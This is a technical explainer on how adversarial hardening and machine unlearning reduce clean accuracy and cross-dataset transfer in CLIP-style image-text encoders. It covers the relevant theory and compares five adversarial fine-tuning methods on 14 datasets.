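# The safety-utility trade-off in CLIP-style encoders: accuracy and transfer lost to hardening and deletion

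## How CLIP-style encoders work and how their losses are measured

A CLIP-style encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of an image and its description more similar. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

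Web data on that scale includes unwanted material, such as pornography, violence and private details about real people. The encoders can also mislabel a picture after changes too small to see. Developers can train a finished encoder further to deal with either problem, but the extra training usually makes it worse at ordinary tasks. The safety-utility trade-off is how much accuracy the encoder loses on those tasks for a given amount of protection or deletion.

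The same loss would matter less in a single classifier, which does only one job. Many systems can take an encoder's embeddings as input, and *SALMUBench* (Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez, 2026) lists several, including tools for image search, image generation, captioning and question answering. Their developers fitted them to the original embeddings, so damage to the encoder can affect all of them.

### Two encoders and one loss

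The two networks produce embeddings with the same number of entries, so an image can be compared directly with a text. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The symbol $s_{ij}$ denotes the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$.

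Training proceeds in batches of $N$ matching pairs. Radford and colleagues used $N$ = 32,768, which gives 32,768 right pairings and more than a billion wrong ones in each batch. The contrastive loss, which Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, set out in full, rests on two shares for each pair, $p_i$ and $q_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left(\log p_i + \log q_i\right)$$

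The loss compares each image with every text in the batch. It divides each similarity by $\tau$ and exponentiates the result, and $p_i$ is the share of the total that belongs to the image's own text. The share $q_i$ is the equivalent for each text compared with every image. The loss is the negative average of the logarithms of these shares over both directions and all pairs. It is close to zero when nearly all of each total belongs to the matching pair, and about 10.4 when the shares are spread evenly over 32,768 candidates.

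The number $\tau$ is the temperature. A small temperature magnifies small differences in similarity. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, capping the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100.

The loss only compares similarities. A dog photo has to be closer to the sentence "a dog on a lawn" than to the other texts in the batch, but its similarity to that sentence doesn't have to reach any particular value.

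### Zero-shot classification

An encoder that matches images with text can also classify images. To sort photos into dogs, cats and horses, the user writes one sentence per class, usually from a template such as "A photo of a dog." The text encoder embeds the three sentences, and the image encoder embeds each photo. The predicted label is the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photo's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because nobody has trained the encoder on that dataset.

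In an invented example, the cosine similarities are 0.27 for dog, 0.24 for cat and 0.21 for horse. Dividing them by a temperature of 0.01 gives 27, 24 and 21. Exponentiating these values and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities of about 95.0% for dog, 4.7% for cat and 0.2% for horse. The prediction of "dog" looks confident, although its cosine similarity is only 0.03 higher than that of "cat".

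Any later training that slightly moves the embedding of the photo or of one of the three sentences can change the answer. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a classifier on demand, so a change to the text encoder changes every classifier that people later build with it.

### Hardening

Hardening means further training that makes an encoder resist manipulated inputs or stop responding to unsafe content. The two aims call for different methods.

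An attacker can manipulate an input, such as the dog photo, by changing its pixels, none by more than a fixed perturbation budget ε. A budget of 1/255 lets each colour value change by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which no viewer will notice. If the change moves the similarities to 0.24 for dog and 0.26 for cat, the model assigns cat a probability of about 88%.

The standard remedy is adversarial training, and its min-max form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With the budget written in, it is

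$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the perturbation. $L$ is the training loss, which is high when the network is wrong. The formula reads from the inside out:

1. Hold the weights still and search for the perturbation, within the budget, that raises the loss most.
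2. Hold that perturbation still and adjust the weights so that the loss on the altered image falls.
3. Go on to the next batch and search again, because the old perturbations may no longer work on the new weights.

Adversarial fine-tuning applies this to an encoder that has already been trained. Xing and colleagues describe the usual version, in which the developer adjusts only the image encoder, using a labelled collection such as ImageNet, which has over a million photos in 1,000 classes. The training teaches the encoder to place each altered photo near the sentence for its correct class. It optimises only for altered images from one dataset, but the developer hopes that the encoder's behaviour on ordinary images from every other dataset won't change.

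Unsafe content needs something else, since an unsafe picture can be entirely genuine. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, proposed redirection, which moves the embedding of unsafe content towards that of safe content. Let $t^{\star}$ be an unsafe sentence, $c(t^{\star})$ the same sentence without the unsafe part, $\mathcal{T}_0$ the original text encoder and $\mathcal{T}$ the altered one. The goal is

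$$\mathcal{T}(t^{\star}) \approx \mathcal{T}(c(t^{\star})) \approx \mathcal{T}_0(c(t^{\star}))$$

The first half is the safety requirement that the altered encoder treat the unsafe sentence as if the unsafe part were missing. The second half is the utility requirement that the clean sentence keep its original embedding, so that existing systems can use the new encoder without adjustment. A matching condition applies to images. In practice no perfect cleaning function exists, so Poppi and colleagues train on pairs of unsafe and safe items. One set of loss terms pulls each unsafe item's embedding towards the original embedding of its safe partner, and another discourages changes to the safe items' embeddings.

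### Deletion at three grains

Deletion, or machine unlearning, changes a trained model to remove chosen knowledge. The developer chooses a forget set, the data whose influence the model should lose, and a retain set, the data on which it should keep its performance. *CLIPErase* (2024) counts deletion from an encoder as successful if zero-shot classification, text-to-image retrieval and image-to-text retrieval all fail on the forget set but still work on the retain set.

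How hard that is probably depends on how finely the request cuts.

The broadest unlearning request covers a whole class. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) includes tests of this on ImageNet classes such as "school bus" and "castle". The goal is to lower zero-shot accuracy on the chosen class while preserving accuracy on the other classes.

A subgroup is a subset of the images in a class. The developer wants the model to forget those images but still recognize the rest of the class, which is hard because the two parts share a name and most of their appearance. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) therefore reports scores on the target images, the part of ImageNet to keep, and outside datasets such as CIFAR (small pictures of everyday objects) and a set of food photos.

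The narrowest deletion request covers a single image-text association, like the link between a face and a phone number. Selvas-Sala and colleagues study these requests using invented people, each with a synthetic face and made-up details such as a job, an email address and a blood type. If a request covers only a person's phone number, the encoder should still recognise the face and link it to the job.

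At this level of detail, testing on the retain set is not enough. Deletion methods usually train on retained data while they delete, so a good score there may show only that the model was trained on those examples. The score can therefore hide collateral loss, which is any fall in performance on something that was not meant to be deleted. Held-out associations can reveal this loss because they should survive deletion but are never used in training. Selvas-Sala and colleagues hold out other facts about the same people, such as the job in the example above, and facts about people whom the deletion request does not cover.

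### Accuracy, clean and robust

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the encoder labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack has altered them within the budget. An image that the encoder gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure in both, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy on the same images. A robust accuracy score is hard to interpret without its budget, since scores at 1/255 and 4/255 measure resistance to attacks of different strengths.

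Cross-dataset transfer is accuracy on datasets that played no part in the hardening or deletion. If a developer hardens an encoder on ImageNet, its scores on flower species or satellite photos count as transfer, but its ImageNet score does not. Researchers measure transfer on both clean and attacked images.

Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy because nobody can try every perturbation, so the result depends on how good the attack is. The common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss, takes a small step that way, pulls the image back inside the perturbation budget if the step went too far, and repeats. PGD tests whether a fixed number of these steps finds a mistake. Xing and colleagues use two steps in training, where speed matters, and ten in testing.

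PGD may fail to find an adversarial example because none exists or because it searched badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces some bad searches to PGD's fixed step size and others to the loss it maximizes. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions but puts almost all of its probability on its first choice. The slope of the loss then shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow and makes the classifier look robust when it is as fragile as before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) is the well-known warning about defences that owe their good scores to failures like these.

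Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that rescaling the model's outputs cannot flatten. The third, FAB, looks for a nearby image that the model labels differently. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 altered images and checks the model's output for each. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The user has no settings to tune, which removes one way to make a favoured defence look stronger. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

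Every robust accuracy figure is an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it. A weak test can therefore overstate how much protection a defence provides in return for the clean accuracy it loses. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible.

### Two traps in the figures

A fall in accuracy from 60% to 45% is a drop of 15 percentage points, or a relative drop of 25%. Papers are careless about this distinction. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) puts a per cent sign on differences between two accuracies, which are in percentage points, so a reader who takes the sign literally will think the loss is smaller than it is. For robust accuracy, the relative change can be so large that it is useless, because the starting value is often near zero. A rise from 2% to 30%, for example, is 28 points but a relative increase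 of 1,400%.

Papers in this field often report one mean accuracy over many datasets, which can also mislead because the datasets differ from paper to paper. Yousaf and colleagues average over 11 datasets, five of which are ImageNet and its variants. Xing and colleagues average over 14, with no ImageNet but with satellite images, aircraft models and a test of which country a photo comes from. Only five datasets appear on both lists. The first group also mainly uses a larger version of CLIP (ViT-L/14) than the second (ViT-B/32). Unmodified CLIP averages 74.3% in the first paper and 62.0% in the second, a 12-point gap that has nothing to do with safety training.

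Averages over 11, 13 and 14 datasets are three different measures. A ten-point fall on one dataset lowers an 11-dataset average by 0.9 points and a 14-dataset average by 0.7. The reliable comparison is between an altered encoder and its own unaltered original, tested on the same datasets in the same paper. If one paper reports an eight-point drop and another reports a five-point drop, that does not establish that the second method harms the encoder less.

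## Theory: why changing some embeddings moves others

Developers who harden an encoder or delete something from it want its other outputs to stay the same. There are three main arguments for why some change anyway. Some of the patterns an encoder relies on may be too fragile to survive hardening. Training on one narrow dataset can leave parts of a network mismatched with each other. And a concept shares part of its embedding with neighbouring concepts, so removing it also removes part of their embeddings.

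### Fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that very high clean accuracy can rule out high robust accuracy, however much training data there is. Their proof uses an artificial task. Each example has a label $y$, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and $d+1$ numerical features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma y, 1)$$

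The feature $x_1$ matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%. The other features are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted towards the label by a small amount $\gamma$. Any one of them barely predicts the label, but if there are 10,000 of them and $\gamma$ is 0.03, the sign of their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by $2\gamma$, or 0.06 here, can turn every lean towards the label into an equal lean away from it. The weak features then look exactly like those of an ordinary example with the opposite label. The theorem is that a classifier with a clean error rate of at most $E$ has

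$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,E$$

With $p$ = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most $19E$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%.

In ordinary data $x_1$ is wrong 5% of the time, and the weak features are then almost always right. A classifier with a 1% error rate can get at most a fifth of these cases wrong, so it must follow the weak features at least four times in five when they disagree with $x_1$. If an attacker flips the weak features on an example where $x_1$ is right, the classifier has the same kind of disagreement to resolve, so it picks the wrong label at least four times in five. Such examples make up 95% of the data, so accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ avoids this problem and is 95% accurate with or without the attack, but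 its clean accuracy is at least four points lower.

The result requires a perturbation budget of at least $2\gamma$ and $p < 1$, since a robust feature that was always right would remove the conflict. It also assumes that no classifier for the task is both very accurate and very robust. This seems wrong for many photo datasets, because people can usually recognise a dog despite small changes to the pixels. Tsipras and colleagues reply that a network may use fragile features even where it doesn't have to, and will then lose accuracy when robust training removes them. That is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than the theorem, because such a loss comes from how the network learned and better training might avoid it.

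The theorem covers every classifier, so it applies to a CLIP-style encoder with a fixed set of class sentences on any task with this structure. But there is no obvious way to tell whether satellite photos or flower species have the structure, or what $p$ would be for them. The usual theory also assumes one known task, while the encoder faces many. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, define zero-shot robustness as an average over tasks that the developer has not seen, while the attacker knows both the task and the right labels. Having many tasks probably makes the conflict worse, since a fine texture that is useless for telling dogs from cats may be the only thing that separates two species of flower.

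There is little direct evidence about the mechanism inside CLIP. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) replaced the layers of standard CLIP, step by step, with those of a hardened version. Robustness levelled off early, and the layer that first processes the image and the first attention block mattered most. Early layers respond to fine local patterns, so this result fits the idea that hardening changes which patterns the encoder uses. The paper still calls the mechanisms behind the trade-off "largely under-explored".

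### Narrow training data

Hardening usually relies on a single labelled dataset, and training on one dataset can reduce transfer even when the training involves no attacks. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network. Linear probing freezes the network and trains only a final layer, the head, which turns features into answers. Full fine-tuning trains both. On new images of the same kind as the training data, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. On ten test sets of other kinds, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%.

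One of the networks was a CLIP encoder trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, which has drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, fine-tuning scored 52.4% and linear probing 70.6%. On ImageNetV2, a close copy of the original dataset, fine-tuning scored higher, 71.5% to 69.7%.

Kumar and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network, whose output for an input $x$ is $v^{\top}Bx$. The matrix $B$ extracts the features and the vector $v$ is the head. Gradient descent changes $B$ only in the directions spanned by the training inputs, so inputs orthogonal to all of them keep their old features. The head also adapts to the new features of the training inputs, so it no longer suits the old features that the orthogonal inputs still have.

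For example, suppose the right answer is the sum of two inputs, and the pretrained features weight both equally, at 0.707 each. Every training example is (1, 0), with the answer 1.

- Linear probing sets the head to 1.414, which makes the output right for every input, including ones it never saw.
- Full fine-tuning from a head of 0 moves the head and the first weight together. Training ends with a head of 0.88 and weights of 1.13 and 0.707. The output for (1, 0) is 0.88 × 1.13, or 1, so the training error is zero. For (0, 1), where the answer should also be 1, the output is 0.88 × 0.707, or 0.62.

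The general theorem puts a floor under the error on unfamiliar data. When the pretrained features are perfect, it is

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{out}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma}\;\frac{c}{\sqrt{k}}\;\frac{\min\left(\varphi,\; \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert\right)}{\left(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert\right)^2}$$

Here $L_{\text{out}}$ is the mean squared error on unfamiliar data, $\sigma$ measures how much those data vary in their least varied direction, $k$ is the number of features and $w_\star$ is the correct overall predictor. The number $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the pretrained features depend on directions that the training data lack, and $\varphi$ measures how far the head starts from the correct one. The floor holds at every moment of training, so stopping early can't remove it. In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point using the unfamiliar test data, and fine-tuning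 still reached only 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for linear probing.

The lower bound on error drops to zero if the head starts out correct. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. Average accuracy was 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% on unfamiliar data, better than with either method alone.

CLIP's head is a set of sentence embeddings that are already good, and in the usual adversarial fine-tuning, as Xing and colleagues describe it, those embeddings stay fixed. The theorem assumes a head that starts random or zero and changes along with the features, so it doesn't prove that hardening an image encoder must damage transfer.

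The same linear model does suggest another route to damage. Take one training image $x$ with class sentence $v$, and let $r$ be the amount by which their score falls short of its target. After one gradient step of size $\rho$ with the sentence fixed, the score between any other image $x'$ and any other sentence $v'$ changes by

$$2\rho\, r\,(v'\cdot v)(x'\cdot x)$$

The change is the product of the overlap between the sentences and the overlap between the images. Training on dogs would therefore affect wolves more than it affects teapots. Adversarial training tends to make $r$ large because it uses worst-case images.

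Real encoders are nonlinear, and their features don't divide cleanly into those that move and those that stay fixed. Kumar and colleagues measured how far the features of animal photos moved as they fine-tuned a deep network. The average distance was 0.0188 for the kinds of animal in the training data and 0.0167 for other kinds. Features of the other kinds moved less, as predicted, but still 89% as far.

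### Overlap with the deleted concept

Deletion moves embeddings on purpose. The question there is how much of the movement lands on other concepts, and Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ICED*, give a theorem about it. Their deletion method writes an image's embedding $h$ as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder:

$$h = \sum_{i \in T} w_i c_i + \sum_{j \in R} w_j c_j + \text{remainder}$$

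The set $T$ holds the concepts to delete and $R$ the others. The concept vectors all have length 1, and no weight is negative. Ideal deletion drops the first sum and leaves an embedding $\tilde h$. Now take a text query $p_R$, also of length 1, for something that should survive, and suppose that its overlap with each deleted concept is at most $\eta$ in size. Then

$$\left| p_R \cdot h - p_R \cdot \tilde h \right| \;\le\; \eta \sum_{i \in T} w_i$$

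The bound holds because the two embeddings differ only by the deleted sum, and each term in that sum can change the score by at most its weight times $\eta$. If the target's query overlaps with every deleted concept by at least $\alpha$, the target's score falls by at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of the deleted terms. Deletion is selective when $\alpha$ is much larger than $\eta$.

That condition holds for unrelated concepts but fails for neighbours, so the guarantee is weakest for the concepts that need it most. If the target is one breed of dog, $\eta$ may be tiny for "castle" but nearly as large as $\alpha$ for another breed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping concepts make selective deletion harder. Overlap also limits forgetting, because whatever the neighbours share with the target remains and can still give the target's query a substantial score.

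In a three-dimensional example, let the target concept be $t$ = (1, 0, 0), a neighbour $n$ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a rival class $r$ = (0, 0.7, 0.714). An image of the neighbour and its text both have the embedding $n$. Deletion removes the part of the image embedding that lies along $t$, leaving (0, 0.6, 0), and then rescales the result to length 1, giving (0, 1, 0). A distant concept, (0.1, 0.995, 0), goes through the same steps.

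| Similarity | Before | After removal | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's image to its own text | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Neighbour's image to the rival's text | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Distant concept's image to its own text | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The encoder now labels the neighbour as the rival, although the deletion targeted neither concept. The distant concept hardly moves. In general, if an image matches its text perfectly before deletion and overlaps with the target by $a$, its similarity to that text after deletion is $\sqrt{1-a^2}$. The similarity therefore falls slowly at first and then quickly, from 0.87 at an overlap of 0.5 to 0.31 at 0.95.

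The theorem limits the change in the neighbour's score to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which is how much the score falls before rescaling. The limit for the rival is zero, and its score stays at 0.42 until rescaling raises it to 0.70. Lin and colleagues' bound applies only to the unscaled scores. Rescaling multiplies all of an image's scores by the same number, so the label with the highest score stays the same. It can still change the results of an image search, which ranks different images against the same text, because images that have lost different amounts are rescaled by different numbers.

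The result in this example depends on two details. First, the deletion changed only the image. If the neighbour's text also lost its $t$ component, it would become (0, 1, 0) like the image. Their similarity would return to 1 and the label would be right, though the lead over the rival would be 0.30 instead of 0.58. Second, the example gives the neighbour's image a weight of 0.8 on the target. A decomposition that included the neighbour in its list of concepts could put all the weight on the neighbour, and deletion would then leave the image unchanged. ICED builds its list mainly from the images it has to forget, so a neighbour that rarely appears in those images may be missing. The theorem also describes exact subtraction, whereas the method trains the encoder to approximate it.

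A developer can add a term to the objective that penalises changes to certain concepts, but this does not guarantee that they will stay the same. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) discusses edits that solve for the new weights in one step, by least squares. This minimises the total error across the concepts to erase and the concepts to keep, but the error on an individual concept can still be large. Protected concepts can therefore degrade, particularly when they are correlated with the concept being erased.

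### Can projection forget perfectly?

Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, make a stronger claim, which is that projection cannot forget a group perfectly when its embeddings are entangled with those of the groups to keep. They tried to make CLIP forget young women in a set of celebrity photos. Their method takes the mean image embedding of the forget group, $\mu_f$, and of the others, $\mu_r$. With $u$ as the unit vector along $\mu_f - \mu_r$, it changes every image embedding $\phi$ to

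$$\tilde\phi = \text{normalise}\big(\phi - (\phi\cdot u)\,u\big)$$

The text embeddings get the same treatment. The two means had a cosine similarity of 0.929, and CLIP still labelled 64.3% of the young women correctly afterwards. Haruna and colleagues say perfect forgetting is geometrically impossible here because perfect linear erasure requires the forget and retain directions to be at right angles, a result they attribute to *LEACE* (2023).

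*LEACE* instead proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every group has the same mean embedding. A linear predictor outputs a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant, and convex losses include the usual training losses. The theorem has no condition about right angles, and subtracting the component along $\mu_f - \mu_r$ makes the two means equal whatever the angle between them. *LEACE* states in an appendix that this kind of projection always achieves linear erasure.

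Two means of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.929 can have the coordinates (0.982, 0.188) and (0.982, −0.188). They differ only in the second coordinate. The projection sets that coordinate to zero, so both means become (0.982, 0). A high similarity shows that the groups have a lot in common on average, but a projection can still remove the difference between their means.

One possible reason CLIP still recognised most of the young women is that the final rescaling stretches each embedding by a different amount, which can separate the means again. A more basic problem is that accuracy on the forgotten group doesn't measure how much information is left. A classifier that labels every photo "young woman" scores 100% on young women, even though it uses no information from the photos. Testing whether the information is gone would require training a new linear classifier on the projected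 embeddings.

Haruna and colleagues also found that stronger projection restored the original behaviour, which they interpreted as a sign of entanglement. But this follows from the projection formula and would happen with any two groups. If a strength $\lambda$ multiplies the part subtracted from both the image and the text embedding, their dot product before rescaling changes by $\lambda(\lambda-2)(\phi\cdot u)(w\cdot u)$, where $w$ is the text embedding. At $\lambda=2$ the change is zero, because both vectors are reflected across the hyperplane perpendicular to $u$, and every similarity returns to its original value.

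The impossibility claim therefore fails, at least for linear erasure. But the direction that separates young women from everyone else probably also helps separate old women from old men, so removing it takes information from the groups that should stay.

The information lost to erasure depends on how many directions must be removed. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) considers erasing a whole second embedding from a first when every direction of the first is correlated with the second. The only linear map that removes all the correlation sends everything to zero, even though some of the correlations are small, because exact erasure requires every correlation to be zero. Erasing a yes-or-no attribute loses much less, since the attribute takes up a single direction.

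*LEACE* suggests that removing a concept from embeddings can leave accuracy on other tasks nearly intact. After gender was removed from the language model BERT's embeddings of short biographies, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Methods also differ in how much they delete. To remove parts of speech from BERT's embeddings, an older method deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while the new one deleted 17. These results may not carry over to photos, or to a target much narrower than gender, such as one person's phone number.

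*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even after perfect linear erasure, nonlinear predictors may still recover the attribute, and a ranking can still reveal it when the groups' mean scores are equal. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0, while 90% of group B score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both groups average 0, but a random member of B outranks a random member of A 90% of the time. This matters for encoders because people often use them to rank search results.

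### The size of the losses

None of these results predicts how many points a real encoder will lose. The robustness theorem requires $p$, the fine-tuning theorem requires the distance from a perfect head, and the deletion theorem requires overlaps and weights that depend on the list of concepts. The deletion theorem also gives only an upper limit on how much a score changes, and it doesn't show whether any label flips.

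Hardening methods with the same training data and budget can reach different trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness, so the data alone doesn't determine the trade-off. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compares several hardened versions of CLIP, all trained on a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, unmodified CLIP has a clean accuracy of 85.1%. With a training budget of 1/255, TeCoA lowers this to 64.6%, while PMG-AFT lowers it only to 70.7%. PMG-AFT is also more robust, with 10.2% accuracy under a 4/255 attack against TeCoA's 7.7%, so at least six points of TeCoA's clean accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 were avoidable.

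The effect of extra hardening on clean accuracy varies just as much between datasets. Raising TeCoA's training budget from 1/255 to 4/255 lowers its clean accuracy on STL-10, another set of everyday objects, from 87.4% to 81.7%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rises slightly, from 64.6% to 65.2%, and robust accuracy improves on both datasets.

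## Adversarial fine-tuning methods compared on the same datasets

TeCoA and PMG-AFT can lose different amounts of clean accuracy even when trained on the same images with the same perturbation budget, because their training objectives differ. Every method in this section alternates search and training in a min-max loop. The methods differ in the quantity the search maximizes, the target that training matches the altered image to, and how strongly the objective keeps the encoder close to its original version.

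### Five training objectives

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the oldest and simplest. It is the usual adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, with the text encoder frozen. The search lowers the probability of a photo's correct class, and training raises it again. With $s_k$ as the cosine similarity between the altered photo and the sentence for class $k$, and $y$ as the correct class, the loss is

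$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_y/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

No term in this loss refers to the original image encoder. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, describe two resulting problems. The loss contains only ImageNet's sentences, so an image's embedding can drift relative to sentences about anything else. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so training can change the lengths arbitrarily. That doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it can harm systems that use the raw embedding.

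Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses no labels and no text. With $\phi$ as the encoder in training and $\phi_0$ as the frozen original, its loss is

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\| \phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x) \right\|^2$$

The search pushes the altered photo's embedding as far as possible from the one that the original encoder gave the clean photo, and training pulls it back. A perturbation of zero is also within the budget, so a low loss means that clean photos keep their embeddings too. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this protects the similarity to every text $t$, whether or not it appeared in training. With $\psi$ as the text encoder,

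$$\left|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\right| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|}{\max\left(\|\phi(x)\|,\|\phi_0(x)\|\right)}$$

For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.05, no similarity changes by more than 0.01. A photo that was 0.03 closer to "dog" than to "cat" stays at least 0.01 closer to "dog" and keeps its label. If the embedding moves by 0.1, the bound no longer guarantees that the label stays the same.

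*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) introduced PMG-AFT, which keeps TeCoA's loss and adds a second branch to preserve the original encoder's general abilities. As Xing and colleagues present it, this branch compares probabilities over the class sentences using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. One term compares the trained encoder's predictions with the original's on the same altered photo. The other compares the trained encoder's predictions for the altered and clean versions of the photo.

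TGA-ZSR comes from Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*. An image encoder computes features for each patch of a photo before it pools them into one embedding. Multiplying each patch's features by the embedding of the correct class sentence gives a map of where the encoder finds evidence for that class. Yu and colleagues noticed that attacks move this evidence, for instance from an animal's head to the background. Their loss therefore adds two distances between maps to the classification loss:

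$$L = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \alpha\,\|A(x+\delta) - A_0(x)\| + \beta\,\|A(x) - A_0(x)\|$$

Here $A$ is the map from the trained encoder and $A_0$ is the map from the original. The $\alpha$ term restores the map of an altered photo, and the $\beta$ term keeps the map of a clean photo unchanged.

Xing and colleagues' AdvFLYP (adversarially fine-tune like you pretrain) replaces ImageNet and its class labels with one million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. The search alters all 256 images in a batch together to raise CLIP's contrastive loss, and training matches each altered image to its caption rather than the other 255. A regularised version adds two penalties. The logit-level penalty works like PMG-AFT's second branch, but over the captions in the batch. The feature-level penalty makes the same two comparisons directly between embeddings. The text encoder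 stays frozen. When Xing and colleagues trained it as well, clean accuracy fell by two points and robust accuracy by almost four.

### Results on 14 datasets

Xing and colleagues retrained the four older methods on the full ImageNet, starting from the released code. They used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and a budget of 1/255 in both training and testing. The 14 test datasets don't include ImageNet, so every score measures cross-dataset transfer. Besides PGD and AutoAttack, they ran the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which uses a different loss. All figures are average accuracies in per cent.

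| Encoder | Clean | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | Mean of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unmodified | 62.03 | 3.06 | 3.94 | 0.05 | 2.35 |
| FARE | 59.45 | 21.92 | 23.35 | 20.97 | 22.08 |
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 33.77 | 33.04 | 32.17 | 33.00 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 35.85 | 34.87 | 33.89 | 34.87 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28 | 37.93 | 38.24 | 0.07 | 25.41 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27 | 35.99 | 35.90 | 34.94 | 35.61 |
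| AdvFLYP, regularised | 55.84 | 39.15 | 38.30 | 37.74 | 38.39 |

TeCoA lowers clean accuracy by 10.7 points. PMG-AFT uses the same photos, lowers it by only 7.8 points and is also more robust, so about three points of TeCoA's drop come from its objective and bring no gain in robustness. Regularised AdvFLYP lowers clean accuracy by 6.2 points and has the highest robust accuracy.

FARE loses only 2.6 points of clean accuracy, 3.6 fewer than regularised AdvFLYP, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 16.8 points lower in this comparison. Which method is better depends on how often a system will receive manipulated images.

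The loss varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Under TeCoA, accuracy on Food101, a set of food photos, falls from 83.83% to 55.79%, while on STL10 it falls only from 96.41% to 91.48%. It falls 18 points on car models and 14 on flower species. On Country211, which tests whether a model can identify where a photo was taken, it falls just seven points, but that is nearly half of CLIP's original 15.26%.

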